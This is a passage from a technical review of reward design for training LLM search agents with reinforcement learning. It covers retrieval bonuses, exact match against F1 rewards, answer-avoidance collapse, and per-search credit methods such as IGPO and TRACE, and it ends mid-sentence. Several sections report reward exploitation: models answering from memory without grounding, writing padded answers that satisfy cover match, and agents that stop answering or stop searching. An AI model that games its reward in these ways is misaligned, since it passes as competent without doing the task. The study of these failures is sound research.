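The best support for the first reason comes from another experiment in the same study. Jin and colleagues trained the 7B base model with PPO on four search engines. The first returned random passages. The second, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. The other two used the encoder E5, one with an approximate index, which is faster but misses some of the closest passages, and the other with an exact comparison.

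| Search engine | Average EM | Searches during training |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.241 | fell quickly towards none |
| BM25 | 0.352 | rose gradually |
| E5, approximate | 0.379 | moderate |
| E5, exact | 0.430 | moderate |

The reward didn't depend on the number of searches, yet the model stopped searching when searches were useless and searched more when each search found less. One test question was which Hells Angel stabbed an audience member at a 1969 rock concert. The model trained on random passages didn't search and answered "Manson". With BM25, the model identified the concert as Altamont, then ran two nearly identical searches that both returned a page about the history of the Rolling Stones, and gave a wrong name. With E5, its first search returned a page about the victim's death, and it answered correctly.

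Most of the difference in scores probably comes from the search engine used in the test, since each model was tested with the engine it had trained with. Jin and colleagues also tested the models with other engines. On Bamboogle, the model trained with BM25 scored 0.280 with BM25 and 0.424 with exact E5, the same as the model trained and tested with exact E5. With Google Search, the model trained with BM25 scored 0.496 and the one trained with exact E5 scored 0.560.

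BM25 sometimes outperforms neural retrievers. Even in this experiment it beat approximate E5 on HotpotQA, by 0.404 to 0.372, and on 2WikiMultiHopQA, by 0.370 to 0.287. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a test set of hard research questions with a fixed corpus, gives a result closer to the usual view that neural retrievers are stronger. When a large neural retriever replaced BM25, accuracy rose and most proprietary models needed one to three fewer searches per question. But *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) reports that BM25 beat neural retrievers in most cases on the same questions once the documents were split into passages. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) likewise found BM25 competitive when it was well configured, returned enough results and was paired with a strong model.

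### Correct answers without evidence

The engine experiment shows that an outcome reward can teach a model how much to search, but it is less clear whether it teaches the model to find and use evidence. In *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 3B instruct model as in Search-R1 and checked how many of its correct answers the retrieved text supported. EM rose on all seven test sets, but the supported share of correct answers fell from 88.3% to 71.8% on MuSiQue and from 84.0% to 42.9% on Bamboogle, so on these two sets the model was increasingly answering from memory. The average share over all seven sets, though, rose slightly, from 75.0% to 76.9%.

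Their explanation is a short piece of algebra. Take a group of $n$ episodes with a binary reward, and let $p$ be the share in which some search returned the gold answer. Let $\Delta$ be the success rate of these episodes minus the success rate of the rest, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. The GRPO advantages of the episodes that found the answer then add up to

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{found}} A_i = \frac{n\,p\,(1-p)}{\sigma}\,\Delta$$

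Suppose three of five episodes find the evidence, and two of those three answer correctly. The other two episodes guess correctly from memory. Each correct episode gets an advantage of 0.5, and the failure gets −2. The advantages add up to −1 for the three episodes that found the evidence and +1 for the two that guessed. Retrieval gets credit only to the extent that it makes correct answers more likely than guessing does. Liu and colleagues also found that 38–51% of the tokens in searches up to the first one that returned the answer belonged to episodes that then answered wrongly, so GRPO penalised those tokens.

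Their remedy keeps the reward and adjusts each token's advantage by at most 10%. Searches up to the first one that returns the answer get slightly more credit or less blame, and a wrong answer given after a search has returned the right one gets more blame. Later searches get slightly less credit, and so do correct answers given from memory when the corpus contains the evidence. This raised the 3B model's average EM from 37.4% to 43.1% and the supported share from 76.9% to 93.4%. A 30-billion-parameter model improved from 46.3% to 52.6%.

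Liu and colleagues argue that such a small correction produces large gains because it always favours searches that find the answer, while the ordinary advantages partly cancel out across episodes. But the method is sensitive to its settings. When they scaled up the correction for every kind of step so that the limit became 15%, the 3B model scored 36.9%, slightly below the baseline.

They also audited the string check that such methods depend on. The check missed the answer in 3.6% of cases when applied to the annotated supporting documents of 90,447 HotpotQA questions, and nearly all of the misses were on yes/no questions. False matches are harder to count. A passage can mention the right name without supporting the answer, and a plain string check matches "no" inside "north".

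### Learning to search before learning to answer

If a retrieval bonus interferes with learning to answer, the model can be trained first to search and then to answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, did this with a method called DeSA. In the first stage, an episode earns 1 if the gold answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text and 0 otherwise, whatever the model answers. The second stage continues training the resulting model with EM as the only reward.

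They had first examined a 3B instruct model trained on EM to see what it had not learned from that reward. In 23.4% of test episodes, the model did not search at all, repeated a query, or made an invalid search call. It retrieved the answer in 43.2% of these episodes and 64.5% of the rest. Hard questions may cause both repeated queries and failed retrieval, so the faults may not account for the whole gap. Two thirds of the episodes in which the model failed to retrieve the answer had none of these faults.

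After both stages, only 7.0% of episodes had such a fault, and the share that retrieved the answer had risen from 59.5% to 64.5%. Average EM was 0.363 for the 3B model and 0.418 for the 7B model, compared with Search-R1's published GRPO scores of 0.336 and 0.396. More than half of the 3B gain comes from Bamboogle, the smallest test set. The 7B gain is more convincing because it comes mainly from the larger sets.

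Wang and colleagues also trained the 3B model in a single stage, with half the reward for retrieval and half for EM. It scored 0.350, lower than with two stages but higher than with EM alone. Unlike Jin and colleagues' reward, this merged reward gives a correct answer full credit only if the model also retrieved it, and a correct answer from memory earns 0.5.

The first stage has to be short. EM peaked after about 50 steps and then dropped abruptly while retrieval kept improving, which is expected because the reward ignores the answer. When Wang and colleagues started the second stage after this drop, the model took much longer to recover and training was less stable. Extra rules for the first stage didn't help. A penalty of 0.2 for faulty searches reduced the faults but lowered the final score to 0.347.

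### Giving the credit to the search itself

Another option is to train searching and answering together but reward them separately. Wei and colleagues tested this on TriviaQA with a 7B model that ran one search and then answered. The search received up to 0.2 for a working call and 0.5 for returning the gold answer. With an outcome reward alone, the GRPO-trained model never called the search tool and scored 0. Merging the search rewards into the outcome reward gave an exact-match score of 0.335. Keeping the rewards separate, so that searches were compared with other searches and answers with other answers, gave 0.501.

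The two successful models retrieved the answer about equally often, in 74% and 79% of cases, so most of the improvement came from better answering. This is probably because the answer turn no longer got credit for a search it had not influenced. However, this version of GRPO takes a lot of compute for longer episodes because it samples several continuations at every turn. With five samples per turn and four turns, it needs 125 episodes per question.

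PPO avoids this problem because it can take a reward at the end of any turn. Wei and colleagues trained a 7B model this way and scored 0.447 on the seven test sets, compared with 0.432 for PPO with an outcome reward and 0.419 for Jin and colleagues' merged reward. But Wei and colleagues scored each turn with a judge model instead of matching strings, so their gain could come from better judgements as well as from assigning credit to the right turns.

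Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, separated these two factors. They generated 14,000 training questions from linked facts in Wikipedia and recorded which passages support each step. This allowed them to compare three measures of retrieval:

- **Answer match** is 1 once a retrieved document contains the final answer.
- **Coverage** is the share of steps for which the model has retrieved the supporting passages.
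- **Ordered coverage** counts a step only if the model has also retrieved the evidence for the steps it depends on.

One of their questions asks which dynasty the father of Burma's king of 1171–1174 belonged to. In one episode, the first search returned a passage identifying the king and another identifying the father's dynasty, but nothing connecting the two men. Coverage was 2/3 and ordered coverage 1/3. Answer match can already be satisfied, because the name of the dynasty is in the text.

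A search earns credit $e_{it}$ only for what it adds to the best value so far, so repeating a successful search earns nothing. Huang and colleagues either merged this credit into the final reward, which was token F1, or added it to the advantage of the query's own tokens:

$$R_i = \text{F1}_i + 0.25 \sum_t e_{it} \qquad\text{or}\qquad A_{\text{query}} = A_i + 0.5\,\frac{L_{it}}{|Q_{it}|}\,z(e_{it})$$

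Here $z$ standardises the credit against searches at the same step in other episodes on the same question, $L_{it}$ is the length of the whole search call and $|Q_{it}|$ is the number of query tokens. They trained a 4B instruct model, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO. With the outcome reward alone, it averaged an F1 of 51.25. With retrieval credit, it averaged:

| Measure | Merged into the final reward | Added to the query |
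|---|---|---|
| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 |
| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Ordered coverage | 52.82 | 52.96 |

Placing the credit on the query improved all three measures, coverage the most. To test whether the credit must go to the right search, Huang and colleagues shuffled it among episodes on the same question. Coverage was then 52.22, and answer match was 50.39, below the model with no retrieval credit.

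The benefit of coverage credit did not come mainly from breaking ties. Using the credit only in groups whose answers all had the same F1 gave a score of 52.07, while using it only in the other groups gave 54.02. Each restriction also reduced the total amount of credit, so the comparison is not exact.

Merged answer match is the closest of these conditions to the 2025 test, and here it raised the score. Huang and colleagues gave the bonus to both correct and wrong answers, used F1 instead of EM as the outcome reward, gave no format bonus, and trained a newer instruct model on questions built to need several pieces of evidence. Any of these differences could explain the different result. The gain was also small, at 2.1 EM points, when the standard error of an EM score on 3,197 test questions is about 0.9 points. Moving merged answer match to the query added only another 0.5 points, while coverage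 on the query improved EM by 3.4 points in total. Huang and colleagues also used these test sets to make decisions during development, which may have inflated the gains.

On 1,200 separate questions, coverage credit raised the average share of evidence retrieved from 27.5% to 32.0%, with almost no increase in the number of searches. At any given level of coverage, however, the answers were about as accurate as before, so the model had apparently not become better at using the evidence it found. *SIGHT* (2026) describes a bonus aimed partly at this skill. A wrong answer receives 0.2 only if the gold answer appears in the evidence that the model extracted from the search results.

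## Exact match against partial credit for overlapping words

Every bonus in the previous section is added to a score for the answer itself. Jin and colleagues used exact match (EM) for that score, and Huang and colleagues used token F1. The two scores differ only on answers that share some words with the gold answer without matching it. Three groups have directly compared the two as rewards. The EM reward produced the worse agent in two of the comparisons. The F1 reward did in the third, because the model stopped answering.

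### A 7B model that did badly with exact match

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made the earliest of these comparisons in *R1-Searcher*, which appeared in the same month as Search-R1. They trained the Qwen2.5 7B base model in two stages. The first stage used only 350 questions, and an episode earned 0.5 for running at least one search and 0.5 for correct format, whatever the model answered. The second stage used 8,148 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and the reward was a score for the answer, minus 2 if the format was faulty.

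Song and colleagues tried three answer scores. Besides EM and F1, they used cover match, which accepts any answer that contains the gold answer. EM and cover match gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, while F1 ran from 0 to 1 as usual. The trained models had these EM scores on the test sets, in percent:

| Reward | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
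| EM | 55.0 | 29.0 | 24.8 | 36.3 |
| Cover match | 53.4 | 51.8 | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| F1 | 58.0 | 55.4 | 45.6 | 53.0 |

Song and colleagues suggest that exact match (EM) is too strict for open-ended questions, where a correct answer can take many forms, but results across the test sets don't fit this explanation well. In *ReSearch*, a judge model marked 63.6% of a 7B agent's HotpotQA answers correct, against 43.5% under EM. On 2WikiMultiHopQA the figures were 54.2% and 47.6%. EM's strictness therefore matters more on HotpotQA, yet Song and colleagues' EM-trained model trailed the one trained with partial credit by only 3 points there and by 26 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

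The −1 for wrong answers does not obviously explain EM's poor result either, because cover match used the same scale and did nearly as well as F1. Cover match is also all-or-nothing, so the experiment favours a more lenient reward but gives little evidence about whether partial credit itself helps. With only one reported run per reward, the EM run may also have got stuck by chance. Its 29.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA is not far above the 25.8% that *ReSearch* reports for an untrained 7B model, both without retrieval and with a single retrieval.

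Cover match does not penalize extra words, so the model learned to write long answers that contained the right one. F1 discourages this because every unnecessary word lowers precision.

### F1 with a floor for correct format

The reward in *ReSearch* adds a small floor to F1:

$$r = \begin{cases} \text{F1} & \text{if F1} > 0 \\ 0.1 & \text{if F1} = 0 \text{ and the format is correct} \\ 0 & \text{if F1} = 0 \text{ and the format is faulty} \end{cases}$$

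The 0.1 replaces an F1 of zero and is never added to a positive one, so an answer with an F1 of 0.5 earns 0.5. As a result, if the gold answer is one word and the model includes it in a 30-word answer, it earns about 0.06, less than the 0.1 for a well-formed answer with no correct word. *MemSearcher* (2025) later used nearly the same reward, but gave 0 to any episode with a format error, even if the answer was right.

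*ReSearch* trained Qwen2.5 models on MuSiQue questions alone, using GRPO with groups of five and an F1 reward with a floor. Its 7B instruct model reached an EM score of 47.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 22.3% on MuSiQue. Search-R1's 7B base model had scored 38.2% and 19.6% with an EM reward, but it had trained on easier questions and saw three passages per search instead of five. The results show that F1 with a floor can train a 7B or 32B model without collapse, but *ReSearch* did not train a version with an EM reward, so whether EM would have done as well remains unknown.

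### When the model stops answering

By early 2026, F1 had largely replaced EM as the reward for search agents. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, tested whether this was an improvement. They rebuilt Search-R1 with the same training questions, corpus and search engine, and trained 3B and 7B models with PPO for 600 steps.

They first changed the prompt. Search-R1 tells the model to reason between tags whenever it receives new information. The new prompt, which they call Fast Thinking, lets the model go straight to a query or an answer. With the EM reward, this raised the average score from 0.403 to 0.422 at 7B and from 0.289 to 0.297 at 3B. They then kept the new prompt and compared rewards:

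| Reward | 7B, EM | 7B, F1 | 3B, EM | 3B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| EM | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| F1 with penalties (F1+) | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

The plain F1 reward came last even when F1 was the test metric. But on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where Song and colleagues' EM run failed, the 7B model trained with F1 had the higher EM score, 0.392 against 0.360.

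For the first 250 steps, the F1 run was stable, and its answers were only a little longer than those of the EM run. Later its training score fell sharply. To find out why, Xu and colleagues looked separately at the two factors that make up the score:

$$\text{average score} = \text{share of episodes with an answer} \times \text{average score of those answers}$$

The first factor dropped while the second stayed roughly level, so the model had stopped giving answers but had not become worse at answering. Xu and colleagues call this answer avoidance, and the 3B model did the same. The test scores in the table are far too high for a model that rarely answers, so they presumably come from checkpoints saved before the worst of the collapse.

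They attribute the collapse to missing and wrong answers both earning 0, so a model that is likely to be wrong loses no reward by not answering and can skip the reasoning. But this is equally true of the EM reward, which did not produce the collapse in this comparison. If anything, F1 gives more reason to answer. If a model gets 30% of questions exactly right and another 30% half right, answering earns an average of 0.30 under EM and 0.45 under F1, while not answering earns 0 under both. The equal reward for missing and wrong answers may explain why a model that has nearly stopped answering gets little push to start again, but it does not explain why the model stopped, or why this happened under F1 and not EM.

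Answer avoidance also occurred without an F1 reward. When Xu and colleagues trained with EM and the original prompt, the model began to produce more and more reasoning tags, and the run eventually collapsed. In one late episode, the question was when the first Curious George book came out. The search returned a page with the date 1941, and the model wrote "1941" in one reasoning block after another but never put it between answer tags. That answer would have scored 0 anyway, because the gold answer is 1939. Shortly before the collapse, the number of reasoning tags in an episode had a correlation of 0.43 with its reward, compared with about −0.05 in a stable run. Xu and colleagues suspect that PPO credited the tags for rewards they had not caused.

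Something similar happened in code search. *CodeScout* (2026) describes agents that search a repository for the places a change should affect. Their reward is the sum of F1 scores for files, modules and functions. The 14B agent often used all its turns without submitting anything, and its reward fell to nearly zero. The developers added a reward of 1 for finishing in exactly the maximum number of turns, which encouraged the agent to submit before it ran out.

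### Penalties for skipping a step

Xu and colleagues added two small penalties to F1:

$$R_{\text{F1+}} = R_{\text{F1}} - 0.1 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{no search}] - 0.1 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{no answer}]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. After a search, a wrong answer still earns 0 but giving no answer now earns −0.1, so the two no longer earn the same reward. An episode with neither a search nor an answer earns −0.2.

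The penalty for not searching addresses the opposite failure, in which the agent stops searching. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) trained the searching part of a multi-agent system with an outcome reward and tested it on 1,000 fixed questions during training. Between steps 300 and 400, the share of runs without a search rose from 0.5% to 100%. Nearly all of these runs ended with an answer, but EM fell from 26.0% to 21.8%, and the agent had not resumed searching by step 500.

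With both penalties, training was stable and F1+ beat EM at both model sizes. But the gain over EM was only 0.007 at 7B, and Xu and colleagues report no repeated runs. They also didn't add the penalties to the EM reward, so the comparison can't separate the effect of partial credit from that of penalizing a failure to answer. Jin and colleagues' format bonus, which a model earned only if it finished with an answer, had improved an EM-trained 3B base model by much more.

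*PiCA* (2026) describes PPO training with a small penalty for each search. Adding this penalty to the F1 reward made training converge faster. The developers credit an additional reward for individual steps with preventing collapse.

The final recipe of Xu and colleagues, Search-R1++, combines the new prompt, F1+ and REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method than PPO. Their separate experiments show how much each change may have contributed to the average EM score:

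| Training recipe | 7B | 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 as they reproduced it (PPO, EM reward) | 0.403 | 0.289 |
| with the Fast Thinking prompt | 0.422 | 0.297 |
| and REINFORCE instead of PPO | 0.437 | 0.328 |
| and F1+ instead of EM (Search-R1++) | 0.442 | 0.331 |

After REINFORCE replaced PPO, switching from EM to F1+ added only 0.005 and 0.003. Most of the improvement came from the prompt and the algorithm. Xu and colleagues could not fully reproduce the scores Jin and colleagues published for Search-R1, 0.431 and 0.303, so the improvement is measured from a lower starting point. Compared with the published 7B score, the whole recipe gains about one point.

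### Three rewards and three seeds on a 0.8B model

In September 2026, Jayadas and colleagues ran the most careful of the three comparisons, on the smallest model. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B on MuSiQue with GRPO in groups of five, using EM, plain F1 or the *ReSearch* reward with its floor of 0.1. They repeated each run with three random seeds, which fix the order of the questions, so runs with the same seed train on the same sequence of questions under all three rewards.

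Computing costs limited the runs to 180, 230 and about 312 steps for the three seeds, where 312 steps is one pass through the training questions. The main comparison therefore uses the best checkpoint up to step 180, a point that all nine runs reached. Average EM on the seven test sets was:

| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean | Mean at full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 | 0.315 |
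| F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 | 0.318 |
| EM | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 | 0.294 |

The untrained model scored 0.092, and training with any of the rewards raised that score a lot. The exact-match (EM) reward gave the lowest scores with all three seeds, and also when Jayadas and colleagues measured token F1 or cover match. The two F1 rewards can't be ranked, because adding the floor raised the score by 0.9 points with two seeds and lowered it by 1.0 point with the third.

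If the choice of reward made no difference, a reward named in advance would come last with all three seeds with probability $(1/3)^3 = 1/27$, or about 0.037. Jayadas and colleagues had chosen EM in advance as the reward to test, but they had not registered a prediction that it would do worse. Including the possibility that EM came first with all three seeds doubles the probability to 2/27, or 0.074. If they had not chosen a reward in advance, the probability that any one reward came last every time would be 3/27, or 0.111. Only the first probability, which assumes they predicted that EM would do worse, is below the customary 0.05. Their earlier pilot on a 0.6B model had suggested that the reward with the floor would do worst.

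The ranking also depends on where the comparison stops. Only seed 44 ran for a full pass. With that seed, the EM run rose from 0.249 at step 180 to 0.318 at step 310 and overtook the run with the floor, which reached 0.309, so EM may just be slow to start. Plain F1 was still ahead at 0.352, the best score of any run, and was improving when the money ran out.

Jayadas and colleagues also chose the best of roughly 18 to 31 checkpoints by its score on the same test questions they report. Picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result, perhaps more for some rewards than for others. By their estimate, the only gap between plain F1 and EM that is clearly larger than this effect is the 6.9 points with seed 44, and that gap shrank to 3.4 points with longer training.

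### Unfinished episodes and the token limit

The EM-trained models lost because they more often failed to give a readable answer. Jayadas and colleagues examined 67,569 test episodes per reward on the four multi-hop sets and found that 22.8% ran out of turns or ended without a readable answer with EM, compared with 12.7% with F1 and 5.0% with F1 and the floor. Success rates were highest after two searches for every reward, and among episodes that finished after two searches, 38.6% of answers were right with EM, 37.8% with F1 and 34.1% with F1 and the floor. This comparison overstates EM's accuracy if its unfinished episodes were mostly on hard questions, but there is no sign that the answers EM-trained models did give were worse.

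In both experiments, the weaker reward did worse in a similar way, by leading to missing answers. That reward was F1 in the PPO runs of Xu and colleagues and EM in the GRPO runs of Jayadas and colleagues.

In the GRPO runs, the cause was mostly length. An episode could not exceed 8,192 tokens, including the retrieved passages, and the untrained model reached this limit in 62–68% of training episodes. An episode cut off at the limit has no answer and earns 0. Both F1 rewards brought the share down to about 1%. With EM, 9.7%, 14.1% and 35.6% of episodes still hit the limit at the end of the three runs. The full-length runs with seed 44 show how differently the models came to search:

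| From step 1 to step 310 | F1 | F1 with floor | EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per episode | 6.6 → 3.4 | 6.5 → 4.3 | 6.5 → 6.2 |
| Total tokens per episode | 6,435 → 3,694 | 6,360 → 4,730 | 6,380 → 6,031 |
| Episodes cut off | 63% → 1% | 63% → 1% | 62% → 36% |

The rewards don't include a term for length, but Jayadas and colleagues propose that the token limit acts as a hidden length penalty, and that F1 makes this penalty effective. Under F1, a model that finishes with a partly correct answer earns more than one that gets cut off, whereas under EM both earn 0, so finishing is rewarded much less often. The models here behaved as this incentive would suggest, while answer avoidance under F1 is puzzling because it goes against the same incentive.

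The evidence only partly supports the idea that the limit acts as a penalty. If it does, reward should rise as fewer episodes get cut off, and this relationship should be weaker under EM. The correlation between reward and the share of episodes cut off was between −0.44 and −0.52 in the six F1 runs. In the three EM runs it was −0.50, −0.38 and −0.20, so only one seed showed a much weaker relationship. Qwen3.5's earlier training may also have given it a tendency to use tools sparingly, and Jayadas and colleagues did not test this with a base model.

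*ReSearch* also used MuSiQue and the same reward as one of these runs, but the number of searches grew throughout training. This is probably because the models searched different amounts at the start. The *ReSearch* developers suspect that their 32B models at first answered from memory instead of searching, whereas Qwen3.5-0.8B began with more than six tool calls per episode. In seven of the nine runs of Jayadas and colleagues, checkpoints that made more tool calls tended to have higher test scores, so shorter episodes mainly make the agent cheaper to run, not more accurate.

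The floor further raised the share of usable answers, but few of the extra answers were right. With seed 42, the share rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, while EM rose by only 0.9 points. The floor can also make a training curve misleading, because well-formed wrong answers earn 0.1. With seed 44, the run with the floor reached the highest training reward of the three but the lowest peak rate of exact matches during training.

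Jayadas and colleagues also suspect that EM suffered from uniform groups. Only about 4.7% of training answers matched exactly at the start, and at that rate most groups of five are uniform. EM produced the smallest gradients with every seed, as this explanation predicts. But they did not log how much the rewards varied within each group, which would have tested the explanation directly. They point out that larger groups might have helped EM as much as a denser reward did.

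### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The three experiments differ in almost everything except the question they ask:

| | Song and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Jayadas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better reward | F1 | EM, unless F1 has penalties | F1 |
| Model size | 7B | 3B and 7B | 0.8B |
| Algorithm | Reinforce++ | PPO | GRPO |
| Episodes per question | 16 | 1 | 5 |
| Training questions | HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, hard ones | NQ and HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
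| Training episodes | about 130,000 | about 307,000 | 58,000 to 100,000 |
| Runs reported per reward | 1 | 1 per model size | 3 |

Model size alone can't explain the results, because F1 did better in runs at 0.8B and 7B, while EM did better in others at 3B and 7B. This explanation has the most direct evidence against it, since Xu and colleagues also saw answer avoidance at both sizes they trained. No group has trained models from below 1B up to 7B with the same recipe.

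Xu and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO only with the exact-match reward. PPO was stable and GRPO often collapsed, so PPO does not generally make models stop answering. The evidence on F1 comes from separate studies and is mixed. Jin and colleagues used F1 plus a format reward to train models to write long answers, and got competitive results with both algorithms. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 0.388 for a 3B instruct model after 300 steps of GRPO with F1, which is respectable for a model of that size.

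GRPO training with F1 can also collapse. *What Broke & Why* describes a 4B search agent whose F1-only run collapsed, with many useless searches, and the author stopped the run at about step 600. A version with additional rewards and penalties did not collapse. This is weak evidence because the book's evaluations of the agent are inconsistent. Wu and colleagues' F1-trained models also collapsed under GRPO, but they produced gibberish. Nobody has published the direct test, which would train the same model with EM and with F1 under both algorithms.

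PPO doesn't compare answers within a group, so it doesn't lose the training signal when every answer in a group gets the same EM reward. That might explain why EM did comparatively well under PPO. But when Xu and colleagues trained their 3B model with EM, it scored 0.315 with GRPO in groups of five and 0.297 with PPO. Tied rewards also probably don't explain the poor EM result of Song and colleagues. They used Reinforce++, which in its standard form compares each reward with the whole batch, so five or sixteen failures on one question still count as failures. None of the three research teams varied both group size and reward in the same experiment.

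The prompt is a stronger candidate, because Xu and colleagues showed that changing it could determine whether an EM run collapsed. They tried F1 only with the Fast Thinking prompt. Jayadas and colleagues found that a short user message raised the untrained model's EM 6.6-fold over a long system prompt, and they fixed their prompt before comparing rewards. The right prompt may make a model answer readily enough that it never starts to avoid answering, but neither group tested this with F1.

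Jayadas and colleagues conclude that F1 does better than exact match unless the model stops answering, and that what makes it stop is unknown. Their plain F1 reward had no floor or penalty to prevent this, yet the model kept answering, so the lack of a format reward isn't enough to make a model stop. Their conclusion fits the existing results, but it doesn't let us predict which reward will do better in a new experiment.

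Two other differences fit the pattern, though no group has tested them either. The first is how often the EM reward is positive at the start of training. Song and colleagues chose questions that a 7B instruct model needed at least ten attempts to answer correctly, and more than half of them took over twenty. Jayadas and colleagues saw exact matches about as rarely at first. Xu and colleagues trained larger models than Jayadas and colleagues did, and used the ordinary questions of NQ and HotpotQA, which a 3B or 7B model should answer correctly more often. EM may therefore do worse than partial credit when successes are rare, but well enough when they are common.

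The experiments also differ in length of training. Xu and colleagues' F1 runs were still stable at step 250, after about 128,000 episodes. Jayadas and colleagues' longest run ended after about 100,000, and Song and colleagues stopped at about 130,000. If answer avoidance under F1 takes that long to develop, the two experiments that favoured F1 may have ended before it could appear. One of the shorter runs does hint at trouble. With seed 43, the test score of Jayadas and colleagues' plain F1 model fell substantially between steps 130 and 190, then recovered to its best value at step 210. They do not report whether the model had stopped answering in between.

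## Rewarding each search by how much it helps: IGPO and TRACE

With an outcome reward, GRPO gives every search in an episode the same credit or blame, regardless of which one found the fact. Rewards for retrieved evidence can give different searches different credit, but they require annotated passages or a string match. Another option is to reward a search according to whether it made the model more likely to give the gold answer.

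### Information gain

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, built this check into a variant of GRPO called IGPO. After each turn, the training program appends a fixed sentence announcing that there is enough information to answer, followed by the gold answer in answer tags. The model doesn't write this text. The program only reads off the probability that the model gives to each of the gold answer's $L$ tokens, and averages them:

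$$p_t = \exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\ln \pi(a_j \mid \text{episode up to turn } t,\; a_{<j})\right)$$

Without the average, a long answer would get a low probability just because it is long. The reward for a search turn is its information gain, $r_t = p_t - p_{t-1}$. The reward for the answer turn is token F1, or a negative value if the format is wrong.

Take the fragrance question from *Search-R1*, whose answer is McComb, Mississippi. The probabilities in this example are invented:

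| Point in the episode | Probability of the gold answer | Gain | Gain in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any search | 0.05 | | |
| After search 1, which finds Britney Spears | 0.10 | +0.05 | +0.69 |
| After search 2, which finds McComb | 0.85 | +0.75 | +2.14 |
| After search 3, which looks up McComb again | 0.86 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

The redundant third search gets almost no reward, but the first gets little too, even though the second depended on it for the singer's name. IGPO therefore also gives each turn credit for what follows. It normalises the rewards of all turns in the group, as GRPO does with whole episodes, and then sums each turn's reward with those of all later turns in the same episode. Without normalisation, and with an F1 of 1 for the answer, the three searches get totals of 1.81, 1.76 and 1.01.

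A group whose answers all score the same still produces a training signal, because the gains differ between episodes even when the answers don't.

IGPO's best scores come from a version that replaces the probabilities in the formula above with log-probabilities and normalises the gains separately from the answer scores. With a 7B model, this version averaged 60.2, compared with 58.7 for the original. In the invented example, it would raise the first search's share of the total gain from 6% to 24%.

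The published examples seem to use log-probabilities as well. One question asks when the mother of Augusta Marie of Holstein-Gottorp was born. The model looked up Augusta Marie, then her parents, then her mother, with gains of −0.39, +0.45 and +0.78. These can't be changes in probability, because the starting probability would have to be at least 0.39 to allow the first drop, but at most 0.16 to allow the total gain of 0.84.

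Wang and colleagues trained instruct models from the Qwen2.5 family with live Google search, up to ten turns per episode and 16 episodes per question. Average F1 on the seven usual test sets was:

| Reward | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of the answer only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both (IGPO) | 48.9 | 60.2 |

Rewarding information gain alone did slightly better than rewarding only the final answer's F1. At 7B, combining the two rewards helped most on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where F1 rose from 57.7 to 72.1, and least on TriviaQA, where it rose from 77.0 to 80.6. PPO with the outcome reward averaged 51.5. The 3B gain is harder to judge because the GRPO baseline looks weak. Jin and colleagues' 3B instruct model had averaged 33.6% on exact match, a stricter metric, though with a different search engine.

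The extra measurement adds less than 0.02% to the time of a training step. Wang and colleagues also checked whether the trained models had merely learned to reach correct answers by bad reasoning. They took questions that both the GRPO and the IGPO model had answered correctly, removed the final answers, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro infer them from the remaining reasoning. Gemini inferred the correct answer in 92.0% of cases from the 7B IGPO model's reasoning and in 89.0% from the GRPO model's.

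### TRACE: credit from a frozen model

IGPO measures progress with the model it is training, so the measure changes with every update. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a frozen copy of the starting model, and applies the idea to much longer episodes. Its agent can take up to 60 actions per question, such as searching, opening a document or looking for a phrase in it.

The program cuts the episode after each tool result. Given the text up to result $k$, the frozen model assigns the gold answer an average log-probability per token, $\ell_k$. This is 0 if the model is certain of the answer and negative otherwise. The distance still to cover is

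$$d_k = -\ell_k + \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon = 0.1$ keeps the distance from reaching zero. The value of the state is the logarithm of how much the distance has shrunk since the start, and a tool call earns the change in value that it causes:

$$V_k = \ln\frac{d_0}{d_k}, \qquad \delta_k = V_{k+1} - V_k = \ln\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A call that halves the distance earns $\ln 2$, about 0.69, whether the answer was nearly certain or very unlikely before the call. Tao and colleagues describe two real calls, one that raised the log-probability from −5.12 to −1.57 and one that raised it from −10.66 to −7.11. Both gained about 3.55, but the first earned a credit of 1.18 and the second earned 0.41, because the second still left the model far from the answer.

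With the invented probabilities from the fragrance example, the calculation is:

| Point in the episode | $\ell_k$ | $d_k$ | $V_k$ | Credit for the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any search | −3.00 | 3.10 | 0 | |
| After search 1 | −2.30 | 2.40 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| After search 2 | −0.16 | 0.26 | 2.47 | +2.21 |
| After search 3 | −0.15 | 0.25 | 2.51 | +0.05 |

A search often only lists links, and the answer becomes likely when the agent opens one of them. TRACE therefore replaces each call's credit with a weighted average of its own and the next two:

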